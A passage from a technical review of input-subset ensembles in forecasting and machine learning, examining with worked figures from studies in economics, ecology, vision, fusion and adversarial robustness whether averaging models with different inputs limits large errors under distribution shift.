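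The experiment tested each specialised network separately, so it does not show whether a single flexible network can match their average. It also dealt only with records that were known to be missing. If a record arrives on time but reads far too high, the masked mean still includes it. A forecaster could build an input-subset ensemble from a single round of training by running the flexible network once with each record alone and averaging the results. However, the ensemble's members would share most of their weights, and so probably many of their errors.

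## Has the method limited large errors in economics, ecology and other fields?

Economists were averaging models with different inputs a decade before the river experiment, mainly to predict stock returns. Unlike a forecaster in an ungauged region, they learn the true return after each forecast and can refit their models. The main danger is that the relation between inputs and outcome changes. For example, a high ratio of dividends to share prices might precede good returns for twenty years and then stop doing so.

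### Stock returns

The usual target is the equity premium, the return on stocks above a safe interest rate. The simplest forecast uses no inputs and predicts the mean of all past premiums. Welch and Goyal had found that many economic variables fit past premiums well but do not consistently beat this historical average on later data. In *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) fitted a separate regression to each variable and averaged the forecasts. The combined forecast beat the historical average significantly and consistently over time. They argue that single regressions do badly because forecasters are unsure which model is right and because the relations between the variables and the premium are unstable.

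Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2013), in *Complete subset regressions*, extended the idea to larger subsets. Given $K$ possible predictors, they fit a linear regression to every subset of exactly $k$ of them and take the plain average of the forecasts. The number of regressions is

$$\frac{K!}{k!\,(K-k)!}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the one-predictor average that Rapach and colleagues used, and with $k = K$ it is the full-input model.

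Elliott and colleagues tested the method on quarterly US stock returns with 12 predictors, including dividend ratios, interest rates and inflation. They fitted the first models to data from 1947 to 1964, then refitted them every quarter to forecast returns from 1965 to 2010. Their score is the out-of-sample $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's mean squared error to that of the historical average. It resembles the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, except that its benchmark is a forecast someone could have made at the time.

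| Predictors per regression | Regressions averaged | Out-of-sample $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.99% |
| 2 | 66 | 4.10% |
| 3 | 220 | 3.92% |
| 4 | 495 | 2.99% |
| 6 | 924 | 0.07% |
| 8 | 495 | −3.72% |
| 10 | 66 | −8.98% |
| 12 | 1 | −16.95% |

Subsets of two or three predictors worked best. The full-input model had a mean squared error 17% above that of the historical average. The number of regressions does not explain the pattern, since there are 66 with two predictors and 66 with ten.

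The one-predictor average even beat the member that turned out to be best. Only five of the 12 single regressions had a positive $R^2$, and the best, based on the ratio of investment to capital, reached 2.28%. The mean of the 12 scores is about −0.74%. The ambiguity decomposition therefore implies that the average improved on that mean because of a spread among members equal to only about 3.7% of the benchmark's mean squared error.

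A forecaster who had to choose a single regression in advance would have done far worse than the best one. Elliott and colleagues repeated the test for 1970 to 2010, each time using only past data to choose each method's settings. Choosing a single regression this way gave an $R^2$ of −9.8%. Choosing the subset size, which was always two or three predictors, gave 1.5%.

Ridge regression came closer to matching the ensemble. With the best penalty in hindsight it scored 2.8%, and a heavier penalty might have scored higher, since this was the heaviest one tested. With the penalty chosen from past data, it scored 0.7%. Elliott and colleagues also ran simulations with eight predictors, 100 observations and various correlations between the predictors. The best subset size beat the best ridge penalty in nine of the ten settings, but never by more than about 0.3 percentage points of $R^2$. The ensemble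 therefore had only a slight advantage with correlated inputs, the case that LeJeune and colleagues left open, though the simulated relations did not change over time.

Much of the full-input model's poor performance may also be due to ordinary overfitting. Its first version had to estimate 12 effects from 72 quarters of noisy returns, which would have been difficult even without a distribution shift.

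### Mean error and crashes

$R^2$ does not show whether the average avoided very large errors, which is what an investor worried about a crash needs to know. The test covers 184 quarters, so a gain of 4.1% equals the squared error of about 7.5 typical quarters. If the error in one crash quarter were four times the usual size, its squared error would equal that of 16 typical quarters, and reducing that error by about 27% would produce the entire gain. Many small improvements in calm quarters could also produce it.

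Elliott and colleagues attribute the large bias of the full-input model to occasional extreme negative forecasts, and they find that the combined forecasts become more volatile as $k$ grows. Averaging models trained on small subsets of the inputs therefore gave less erratic predictions, but such predictions are not necessarily more accurate in a crash.

They also calculated what the forecasts would have been worth to an investor who dislikes volatile returns and can hold between 0% and 150% of their wealth in stocks. Forecasts from subsets of two or three predictors were worth about 2 percentage points of return a year more than using the historical average as the forecast. The calculation penalises volatility in either direction, so it does not isolate the worst quarters.

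### Later tests of stock-return forecasts

The gains have not lasted. Denk and Löffler (2024), in *Predicting the Equity Premium with Combination Forecasts*, found no evidence that combination forecasts could predict the US equity premium in recent decades. Penalised regression and methods that compress the predictors into fewer variables did no better. One important reason they identify for the decline of combination forecasts is that the errors of the individual forecasts have become more correlated.

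The figures from Elliott and colleagues show how sensitive the method is to correlation between the members' errors. If the 12 single regressions are treated as equally accurate, the earlier formula for correlated errors implies a correlation of about 0.96. This is high because most of a quarter's return is unpredictable, and every member misses that part in the same way. If the correlation rose to 0.99 while the members' accuracy stayed the same, the average's $R^2$ would fall from 2.99% to about 0.2%.

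Thomadakis (2016), in *Do Combination Forecasts Outperform the Historical Average?*, tested the approach on monthly German returns from 1973 to 2012, with nine predictors. He tried the mean, the median, a trimmed mean and weights based on past accuracy, and none of them consistently beat the historical average. One predictor, the term spread (the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates), consistently beat it on its own.

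Here averaging diluted a good member, the model based on the term spread, with worse ones. But a forecaster relying on US results would have been unlikely to choose that model, because the term spread was among the worst of the 12 single predictors in the US test, with an $R^2$ of −2.7%. The German data were a better guide, since the term spread also predicted returns within the full sample.

### Many economic series at once

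A single series of returns provides only one history to learn from. Boot and Nibbering (2019) applied the method to a large set of economic data in *Forecasting using random subspace methods*. Their earlier working paper gives detailed results for 130 monthly US series, including industrial production, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. They forecast every month from 1980 to 2014 and refitted the models as new data arrived.

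Each regression included the last four values of the series it predicted, plus a random subset drawn from 131 other predictors, mostly the remaining series. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so Boot and Nibbering averaged over 1,000 random draws. They chose the subset size based on past accuracy.

The random-subset average had the lowest mean squared error of all seven methods on 40% of the series. It beat ridge regression on 67% and the lasso on 71%. But its average advantage over ridge regression was small. Compared with a model using only the last four values of the same series, it reduced mean squared error by 7.7%, and ridge regression reduced it by 7.0%.

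Boot and Nibbering recommend subsets of at least 20 predictors, many more than the two or three that worked for stock returns. The sizes are closer as shares of the available predictors. Boot and Nibbering's results changed little between 15 and 30 predictors, or about 11% to 23% of their 131, while two or three of the 12 predictors for stock returns is 17% to 25%. With 100 predictors per regression, their mean squared error was on average about 25% higher than that of the simple model.

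In *Complete subset regressions with large-dimensional sets of predictors* (Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann, 2015), simulations showed that complete subset regression had a favourable balance between bias and variance when there were many weak predictors. The method can use more predictors than there are observations, because each regression contains only a few.

The test period includes the 2008 financial crisis, so the models were tested under unusual conditions. But Boot and Nibbering ranked the methods by mean squared error over all 420 months, which combines the crisis with long stretches of ordinary data. Their evidence supports better average accuracy across many series, but any reduction in the largest errors has to be inferred from it.

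### Models of rare species

Ecologists use climate, soil and terrain to map where a species can live, but they often have too few examples, because a rare species may have only a handful of recorded sites. Fitting the effects of ten predictors to so few records would invite overfitting. *Overcoming limitations of modelling rare species by using ensembles of small models* (Breiner and colleagues, 2015) examines ensembles of small models, which instead average many models with two predictors each.

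Ten predictors form 45 pairs, so an ensemble with one model per pair has 45 models. Each predictor appears in nine of them, so an error in one climate map directly affects only a fifth of the models. If two predictors take an unfamiliar combination of values in a new region, only one model uses both.

But small models have their own weakness when the correlations between predictors change. Suppose that a species needs only warmth, that warmth and rainfall have a correlation of 0.8 in the training region, and that soil acidity is unrelated to both. All variables are standardized, and suitability equals warmth. The two members that include warmth learn the right rule. The member with rainfall and acidity predicts suitability as 0.8 times rainfall, because rainfall partly substitutes for the missing warmth.

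| Site | True suitability | Average of the three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and wet (+1.5, +1.5) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Warm and dry (+1.5, −1.5) | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The average is almost right where warmth and rainfall go together as usual, and badly wrong where they do not. A model with all three predictors, trained on plenty of records, would be right at both sites. Trained on only a few, it might be wrong at both, which is why researchers use small models.

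A random hold-out would mostly test a model on sites of the first kind. Sites of the second kind were common for the Australian shrub that Mesgaran and colleagues examined, and an ecologist would have to leave out a whole region or range of climates to test a model on them.

### Different cues from one image

In computer vision, *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (Yeo, Kar and Zamir, 2021) combines models that all start from the same image but convert it into different intermediate representations, or middle domains, before making their predictions. One model might use a map of edges and another a blurred copy. The hope is that a change in lighting or image quality will affect some cues more than others.

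The comparison included deep ensembles, a kind of seed ensemble. The cross-domain ensemble was more robust, even when the seed ensemble received the same additional training. The two methods needed almost the same amount of computation. Changing the set of middle domains made little difference to performance. These results are good evidence that the variety of cues improved robustness beyond the effect of the number of networks.

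The protection depends on how accurately the members estimate their own uncertainty, which Yeo and colleagues list as a limitation. For example, suppose one member is off by 1 and another by 10, and the ensemble weights each prediction by one over its estimated variance. The first member's estimated standard deviation is 1.

| Standard deviation stated by the worse member | Its weight | Error of the weighted average |
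|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 8.2 |

Weighting the members by their estimated uncertainty removes nearly all of the worse member's error if its estimate reflects how unreliable it is, but gives a worse result than a plain average if that member is overconfident. Distribution shift can affect both a model's predictions and its uncertainty estimates, so the weighting may fail in the cases the ensemble is meant to handle.

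These members also all receive the same pixels, unlike the members of an input-subset ensemble. If fog hides part of a scene, no member can recover that part, whichever cue it uses.

### A faulty signal in a fusion experiment

A more recent ensemble also uses confidence weights, and its members do receive different inputs. In *Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods*, Poels, Venturini and colleagues (2025) classified the state of the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The plasma may hold its energy poorly (low confinement), hold it well (high confinement), or alternate rapidly between the two. An expert labelled 302 discharges (experimental runs) from 2003 to 2024.

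Several instruments respond to the same change of state, so the inputs are redundant enough to train models on subsets of them. Poels and colleagues grouped the signals by instrument or physical quantity, such as emitted light, density and temperature, and also made mixed groups. They trained 26 neural network members and 26 decision tree members on these groups. Each member averages four models trained on different parts of the data. The ensemble gives more weight to members that were accurate on separate calibration data and to those whose predictions for the current moment have high confidence.

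Poels and colleagues directly tested the effect of a bad input, using a photodiode that detects light from carbon in the plasma. Its signal is one of the main signs of a change in the plasma's state, but it saturates if an operator sets the gain too high. They compared predictions for one discharge under three conditions.

| Condition of the photodiode signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Working | The full ensemble closely matched the expert's labels |
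| Saturated | The neural networks did worst; the trees lost accuracy near transitions; the full ensemble still identified the main phases |
| Removed, with every member that used it | All the ensembles mostly recovered, but were less precise near transitions |

The 26 neural networks in the middle row were already an ensemble trained on different input subsets, and they still did badly because too many of them depended on the faulty signal. Poels and colleagues credit the full ensemble's recovery to its two kinds of model. But the trees received only features calculated from the photodiode signal, never the raw signal, so they may have done better because of their inputs.

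Removing the affected members worked better than averaging over them, but someone first had to notice the fault. That is easier in a laboratory whose staff know the instruments than in a region where an attribute's meaning has changed without notice. A single discharge is also too little evidence to determine how often the ensemble would withstand such a fault.

Discharges with missing signals provide broader evidence that the ensemble is useful in practice. Only about 64% of the discharges had every signal, and in the worst cases only 38% of the ensemble's members could run. One of the best members, a neural network with a mixed group of signals, could classify only 16 of the 34 test discharges. The full ensemble could classify all 34, although some members had better scores on the discharges they could handle.

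The tests under unfamiliar conditions are less informative. Poels and colleagues removed discharges with an unusual combination of plasma shape and pressure from the training data, and show predictions for two of them. The ensemble did well on these except for one long period, which it mislabelled with low confidence. They caution that the training data probably still contained similar discharges.

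Poels and colleagues also show the ensemble's worst test discharge, in which an experimental controller produced unconventional behaviour. The ensemble predicted high confinement for too long, but its confidence fell during much of the mismatch. Without the individual models' results on the same discharge, we can't tell whether averaging improved the worst case. Low confidence can still help flag errors, since the ensemble labelled roughly the most confident 75% of moments in the test data with almost no errors. Leaving the rest blank is an option for a researcher building a database, but not for a controller that must act at every moment.

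### Where the lower tail was measured

The table lists these studies alongside the two river experiments. It labels a gain in the lower tail as measured only if the study compared the ensemble's worst scores with a rival's. Better average accuracy or a single example supports only an inference that the lower tail improved.

| Study | Conditions of the test | Main comparison | Gain in the lower tail |
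|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, river flow | Whole regions held out | Individual members | Measured in box plots, with no failure threshold set in advance |
| Rahmani and colleagues, river temperature | Scattered catchments held out | Full-attribute model | Measured in box plots, which may omit extreme failures |
| Rapach and colleagues, US stock returns | Later periods | Historical average | Inferred from average gains |
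| Elliott and colleagues, US stock returns | Later quarters | Historical average, single regressions, ridge regression | Inferred from mean squared error and less extreme forecasts |
| Thomadakis, German stock returns | Later months | Historical average | None inferred, since average gains were inconsistent |
| Denk and Löffler, US stock returns | Recent decades | Penalised regression and dimension reduction | None inferred, since no method showed predictive ability |
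| Boot and Nibbering, 130 US economic series | Later months | Ridge regression, lasso and simpler models | Inferred from mean squared error |
| Yeo and colleagues, images | Distribution shift | Seed ensembles and other baselines | Inferred from greater robustness |
| Poels and colleagues, plasma states | One faulty signal | Ensembles of a single model type | Inferred from one discharge |

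## Does the method protect against inputs altered on purpose?

In the fusion experiment, one saturated photodiode caused errors because too many of the neural networks used its signal. An attacker could corrupt a signal deliberately, choosing the signal and the moment that would do the most harm. Good average accuracy under random faults therefore offers little protection against someone looking for the cases where the classifier fails.

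An adversary who controls only a few inputs causes an unusual distribution shift, in which those inputs can take any value but the others stay the same. Members that use none of the altered inputs therefore make the same predictions as before. If enough members are unaffected, their votes determine the result regardless of how the others change. Training members on different subsets of the inputs can therefore guarantee that an individual prediction won't change, as well as improve average performance.

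### Counting the votes

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the features among the members so that no two members share a feature, and each member votes for a class. They call this version of the method feature partition aggregation. Altering one feature changes only one member's input, so altering $r$ features changes at most $r$ votes.

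Suppose the leading class has $A$ votes and the runner-up has $B$. The worst case is that all $r$ changed votes move from the leader to the runner-up, which leaves a margin of

$$(A - r) - (B + r) = A - B - 2r$$

The decision stands if $A - B > 2r$. No other class can overtake the leader either, because each starts with no more votes than the runner-up.

Suppose 18 of 25 members vote for one class, 5 for another and 2 for other classes. The margin is 13 votes, so the decision is safe against up to six altered features. Six changed votes would leave the leader ahead by 12 to 11, but a seventh could reverse the result. Even a unanimous vote is safe against only 12 altered features.

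The guarantee also covers altered training data. If an adversary controls a sensor for years, the sensor's readings may be wrong in every training example, but only the member that uses that sensor learns from them. The labels must be correct, because all the members learn from the same labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd also require training to be deterministic, so that a member with unchanged data always gives the same vote.

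For numerical predictions, the method takes the median of the members instead of the mean. Changing $r$ predictions moves the median by at most $r$ places in the original ranking. With 25 members, three altered features change at most three predictions, so the new median must lie between the 10th and 16th of the original predictions. If the 10th and 16th are close, the alterations cannot have moved the median much.

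### Random subsets that overlap

When subsets overlap, one altered feature can change many votes. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) calculate what share of the votes could change. They train one network to classify images from a small random selection of pixels, with the rest marked as missing. To classify a new image, they run the same network on 10,000 random selections of its pixels and take the most common answer.

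Suppose each selection keeps $k$ of the $d$ pixels, and an adversary alters $r$ of them. The share of all possible selections that include at least one altered pixel is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-r}{k} \bigg/ \binom{d}{k}$$

Selections that contain no altered inputs give the same votes as before. If a share $\Delta$ of the selections contain altered inputs, no class can gain or lose more than $\Delta$ of the votes. A class with a share $p$ of the votes therefore keeps its majority if $p - \Delta > 0.5$. The table applies this condition to 784-pixel images, with 45 pixels kept in each selection.

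| Altered pixels | Share of selections affected | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 87.8% |
| 11 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | No share is enough |

There are too many possible selections to try them all, so Levine and Feizi estimate $p$ from their sample and use a cautious lower limit. In their experiments the guarantee can fail with probability up to 5%, although a larger sample would allow a stricter standard. Feature partition aggregation counts every vote, so it has no such uncertainty. Randomised ablation is also limited to inputs altered after training.

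The models can use fixed, overlapping subsets of the features instead of randomly sampled ones. But an adversary would then alter the features that together affect the most models, and finding that worst case exactly is computationally hard in general. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried a version with a simpler, more cautious guarantee, and on small colour photographs it usually did worse than disjoint subsets of evenly spaced pixels.

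### Certified accuracy and its price

A vote can be secure against alterations and still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test cases in which the prediction is right and provably stays right when a given number of features are altered. The median certificate is the largest number of altered features for which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), Levine and Feizi reached a median certificate of 8 pixels, with 96.7% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. Accuracy fell more on more complex images. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 7 pixels and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 78.3%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the median certificate was 16 pixels and accuracy fell from 76.2% to 61.0%.

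These certificates are conservative. When Levine and Feizi tested the digit classifier against an actual attack, the median image withstood changes to about 30 pixels, far more than the guaranteed 8. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, improved the calculation and extended it to the several most likely classes. On ImageNet, the correct class provably stayed among the top three for 69.2% of images when an adversary could alter any five pixels.

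Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with this improved form of randomised ablation on two image datasets and two tabular datasets. One tabular task was to predict temperature to within 3 °C, and the other was to predict house prices to within 15%. The table shows each method at the setting that gave its best median certificate.

| Dataset | Accuracy of one full-input model | Disjoint subsets: accuracy | Disjoint subsets: median certificate | Randomised ablation: accuracy | Randomised ablation: median certificate |
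|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 62.4% | 13 | 64.7% | 10 |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 87.2% | 12 | 93.1% | 10 |
| Temperature | 92.6% | 76.1% | 4 | 75.2% | 1 |
| House prices | 88.1% | 65.5% | 3 | 67.2% | 1 |

The image results use a run-off, in which every member chooses between the two leading classes. The run-off includes the members that first voted for another class, which raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

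Disjoint subsets did better than randomised ablation on the tabular data partly because of the type of model used. Disjoint subsets work with any model, so Hammoudeh and Lowd used decision trees, but randomised ablation needs a model that can handle missing inputs, so they used a linear one. When they used linear models for disjoint subsets too, the median certificates fell to 3 for temperature and 2 for house prices, which is still better than randomised ablation.

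The full-input model was much more accurate than either method on unaltered data. Dividing the features among more members lets the ensemble tolerate more changed votes, but each member then has less information and cannot use interactions between its features and those assigned to other members. The temperature results show this trade-off.

| Members | Accuracy, no alterations | Certified accuracy, 1 altered feature | Certified accuracy, 3 altered features | Certified accuracy, 5 altered features |
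|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 82.5% | 76.3% | 55.5% | 18.4% |
| 21 | 76.1% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 41.5% |
| 31 | 67.1% | 62.8% | 53.4% | 43.9% |

With 128 features split among 21 members, each member receives only about six. That is enough for a fairly accurate temperature forecast because the features overlap in what they measure. Altered inputs would not affect a model that always predicted the same temperature, but that model would be right in only 21.9% of cases.

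Whether the ensemble is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how often someone alters the inputs. Suppose, pessimistically, that a single altered feature always makes the full-input model wrong. An ensemble of 11 members is then the better choice if an adversary alters a feature in more than about 12% of cases. The threshold is higher if the full-input model is sometimes still right after an alteration. A user who cares mainly about avoiding a few disastrous errors might accept the loss of accuracy even if alterations are much rarer.

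### Masking words in text

Later defences use random subsets of words instead of pixels. Wang and Jia (2026) survey several in *EnsembleSHAP*. One, RanMASK, hides most of the words in a text at random, classifies many such copies and takes a majority vote. Another, RA-LLM, helps a chatbot refuse harmful requests by checking its responses to many partly hidden copies of each request. Wang and Jia distinguish such chatbot defences from those with a proven guarantee.

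They introduce a way to find the altered words after a defence has failed. They score each word by how often the copies that include it vote for the final answer. An altered word can change only the votes of copies that contain it, so altered words tend to receive high scores. In a test on film reviews, the five highest-scoring words included on average 89% of the words an adversary had planted, compared with 49% for a standard method of explaining predictions. The scoring takes almost no extra computation because it reuses votes that the defence has already collected.

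Such a tool is useful because the defences can fail. Wang and Jia found that an adversary who could insert or change relatively many words defeated the RanMASK classifier on a significant share of test texts.

### Evenly spread weights in spam filters

Researchers were already trying to make spam filters depend less on a few features, because spammers have an obvious reason to change their wording. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) cites two early papers on robust classifiers, one on feature weighting by Kolcz and Teo (2009) and one on combining several classifiers by Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010).

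Suppose a filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total exceeds 5. If a message contains 20 words with a weight of 0.5 each, the sender would have to remove ten of them to get it through. Averaging linear models with different inputs helps keep the filter from relying on one large weight, as does the training method of Globerson and Roweis.

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) used real email to test the effect of even weights, representing each message by the presence or absence of 1,000 words. All the classifiers performed similarly well on unaltered messages, but an adversary had to change more words to mislead the two with more even weights.

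Spreading weights evenly protects less on its own than voting, which limits a model with an absurd reading to one vote. A word is either present or absent, so it can change a weighted sum only by its weight. But a false rainfall reading can be arbitrarily large, so it can dominate the sum even if its weight is small.

### When many inputs change together

All these guarantees depend on a shift leaving most members unaffected, which is unlikely in a new region or climate. Temperature, rainfall, snow and vegetation may all change together, affecting every member that uses any of them. With 21 members, changes to 11 features could overturn even a unanimous vote if each feature belonged to a different member.

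Randomised ablation has the same limit. If half of the 784 pixels change, the chance that a random selection of 45 includes none of them is less than one in 35 trillion. Under the formula, practically every vote could then change. The ensemble might still predict well, since changed inputs do not always cause errors, but the guarantee no longer applies.

Feng and colleagues did not design their river ensemble to provide this kind of guarantee. All three input selections included the weather, so a false rainfall record would reach every member. A false slope value would reach two of the three members, which is enough to control their median. Giving each member separate inputs would avoid this overlap, but a model with only soil and slope could not predict daily flow.

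The guarantee does not cover a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, because such a change need not alter any input. If the inputs stay the same, each model in the average makes the same predictions as before the change, and all of them may be wrong.

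## When do all the members fail together?

Several problems can make every member wrong at once, including a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Averaging then does little because the members' errors have the same sign and can't cancel.

### Causes of shared failure

All the members can fail together when no available input measures something that matters in the new setting. Suppose a river's flow depends on rainfall and on unmeasured groundwater seeping into the channel. If seepage adds about 1 millimetre a day in the training regions and 4 in the new one, every member predicts about 3 millimetres a day too little, whichever inputs it has. Something similar may have happened in the arid Southwest, where groundwater dominates.

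The members may also fail together if every subset contains the input that shifts. Feng and colleagues gave weather data to all their members, as did Rahmani and colleagues. If wind makes the rain gauges in a new region miss a fifth of the rain, all the members will probably predict too little flow. Forecasters put an input in every subset because every member needs it, so a fault in that input is also likely to cause the largest errors.

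Leaving an input out doesn't always remove its influence, since correlated inputs can take its place. Suppose a catchment's flow rises by one unit for each unit of elevation in the training data, with both on a standard scale, but elevation has no effect in the new region. The share of precipitation that falls as snow has a correlation of 0.9 with elevation and no effect of its own. A member with snow but not elevation learns a weight of 0.9 on snow. For a new catchment at +2 on both inputs, a member with elevation predicts 2 units too much flow, and the member without it predicts 1.8 units too much. The redundancy that Ho wanted lets members do without an input on familiar data, but it also lets them learn that input's misleading effect from the inputs that remain.

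All the members can fail together when the relation between inputs and outcome changes for every member. Suppose a new rule makes reservoir operators hold back more water in spring. Spring flow is then lower for the same weather and land, so every member trained on older records predicts too much flow. Adding the rule as an input would not help, because the training records contain no examples of it.

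Finally, the members usually share their training data and design. Floodwater can flow around a gauge, so the recorded peaks may be too low. Every member that is trained on those low records will then underestimate floods. If all the members are networks of the same type, they may also extrapolate in similar ways.

Training members on different subsets of the inputs helps only when the problem comes from particular inputs. A forecaster can then leave a suspect input and its close substitutes out of some members. No choice of subsets can make up for an unmeasured aquifer, a rule that did not exist during training or a flood that the gauges missed.

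### How many members escape a shift?

Even when errors come from particular inputs, a shift in many inputs can affect nearly every member. If each member has a random subset of the inputs, Levine and Feizi's count for altered pixels also gives the share of members with no shifted input. For example, if one of 20 inputs shifts, a member with 5 inputs has a 15/20 probability of not including it. The table gives the shares for broader shifts and other subset sizes.

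| Inputs that shift | Members unaffected, subsets of 2 | Members unaffected, subsets of 5 | Members unaffected, subsets of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 55% | 24% |
| 4 | 63% | 28% | 4% |
| 10 | 24% | 2% | Less than 0.001% |

When each member is trained on a subset of 5 inputs and two inputs shift, most members are unaffected, so the median still lies within the range of the unaffected members' predictions. When three inputs shift, only 40% of members are unaffected, and the median can fall outside that range. The true shares of unaffected members may be lower than those in the table, because a member can depend on a shifted input through another input that substitutes for it.

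Smaller subsets escape more shifts but omit more information. Suppose that the outcome is the sum of 20 uncorrelated inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that training data are plentiful. An average over all subsets of size $k$ gives each input a weight of $q = k/20$ instead of the correct 1. If $r$ inputs then read 3 units too high while the outcome stays the same, the mean squared error is

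$$20(1-q)^2 + (3qr)^2$$

The first term is the error from omitting inputs, and the second is the error from the false readings. The next table gives the total as a percentage of the outcome's variance, so always predicting the mean would score 100%.

| Inputs per member | No false readings | One false reading | Four false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 81% | 88% |
| 5 | 56% | 59% | 101% |
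| 10 | 25% | 36% | 205% |
| 20 (full-input model) | 0% | 45% | 720% |

When one reading is false, models trained on subsets of 10 inputs do best. When four are false, only subsets of 2 beat predicting the mean, and only slightly. A forecaster choosing the subset size in advance has to guess how many inputs will shift. Small subsets would be more accurate on familiar data if the inputs were correlated, but correlated inputs are also more likely to shift together.

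### Shared errors in ensembles of networks and trees

There is little direct evidence on how far different inputs reduce shared errors. Li and colleagues' scores for rivers in new regions imply that errors were less correlated between networks with different weather records than between networks that all used every source and differed only in their random seeds. Ho's random subspaces made trees disagree much more often than bagging did on DNA sequences, but hardly more often on satellite images.

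Much more research covers ensembles whose members all receive the same inputs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared single image classifiers with ensembles of four networks, on familiar test images and on images from other sources. For single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The ensembles followed the same trend, even when they combined different network designs. They were more accurate than their members under shift, but only as accurate as one would expect of a single network that did equally well on familiar images. When a larger network matched an ensemble's overall performance, both improved on a small network mostly on the same images.

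*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) reports results from nearly 600 ensembles, many trained with an added reward for disagreement among their members. The reward improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Large networks are already confident and right about most images, so pushing them to disagree mostly creates new errors. Mixing architectures helped slightly, but much less than using stronger networks. Among ensembles of decision trees, by contrast, the most diverse were the best.

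*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) relates the error that a majority vote removes to how often members disagree. It divides the rate at which two randomly chosen members disagree by the members' average error rate. With two classes, voting removes a share of the average error that lies between this ratio minus 1 and the ratio itself. If members are wrong 20% of the time and disagree on 30% of cases, the ratio is 1.5 and voting removes at least half of the error. If they have the same error rate but disagree on only 5% of cases, the ratio is 0.25 and voting removes at most a quarter.

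The rule requires, roughly, that narrow majorities are no more common for a wrong answer than for the right one. Theisen and colleagues found that this condition held broadly in practice, but a shift that misleads most members on most cases would violate it.

Theisen and colleagues also found that voting helps much less when each network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, while random forests kept their large gains. They attribute the difference to the way trees grow, although random forests also vary the inputs by drawing a shortlist of them at each split. A tree stops splitting once it fits its training examples perfectly, whereas a network can be far larger than it needs to be.

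Varying the training data reduces shared errors more than varying the seed. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, paired a standard image classifier with others of similar accuracy and counted the images that exactly one model in each pair classified correctly. The table shows four of the pairs, with error correlations calculated from those counts and each model's accuracy.

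| Second model's difference from the first | Only one model right | Error correlation | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 8.5% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| Training objective (SimCLR) | 12.8% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| Architecture (ViT-B/16) | 14.7% | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| Training data and objective (ALIGN) | 23.0% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

Each model was right about 75% of the time. If the errors of the first model and ALIGN had been independent, exactly one of the two would have been right on about 36% of images. So the two models shared many errors despite very different training. All these models received whole images, so the experiment does not show what would happen if they received different parts of the input.

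### Five agents in CoinRun

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a simplified version of CoinRun and counted their catastrophes. Agents are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. Falling into lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure.

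The researchers used between 10 and 200 levels to train five agents that differed only in their random starting weights. They then combined the agents' choices by majority vote or by averaging, and tested both ensembles on new levels. Neither ensemble had significantly fewer catastrophes than the average single agent, although both did slightly better with only 10 training levels.

In a simpler game on a five-by-five grid, averaging nine agents did reduce catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the timing of the danger explains the difference from CoinRun. A bad move on the grid leads to lava at once, but in CoinRun an agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it can't change course in the air.

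The result is a reason for caution about seed ensembles, but it doesn't test input subsets, because all five agents saw the same screen and had trained on the same levels. Averaging failed to help even though the new levels were the same kind as the training levels and came from the same generator.

### Shared errors among large language models

The most recent measurements of shared error come from large language models. The models in these studies usually receive the same question, so the results mainly concern shared training data and design.

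*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar errors, based on 130 models.

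Researchers often convert an error correlation into an equivalent number of independent models:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

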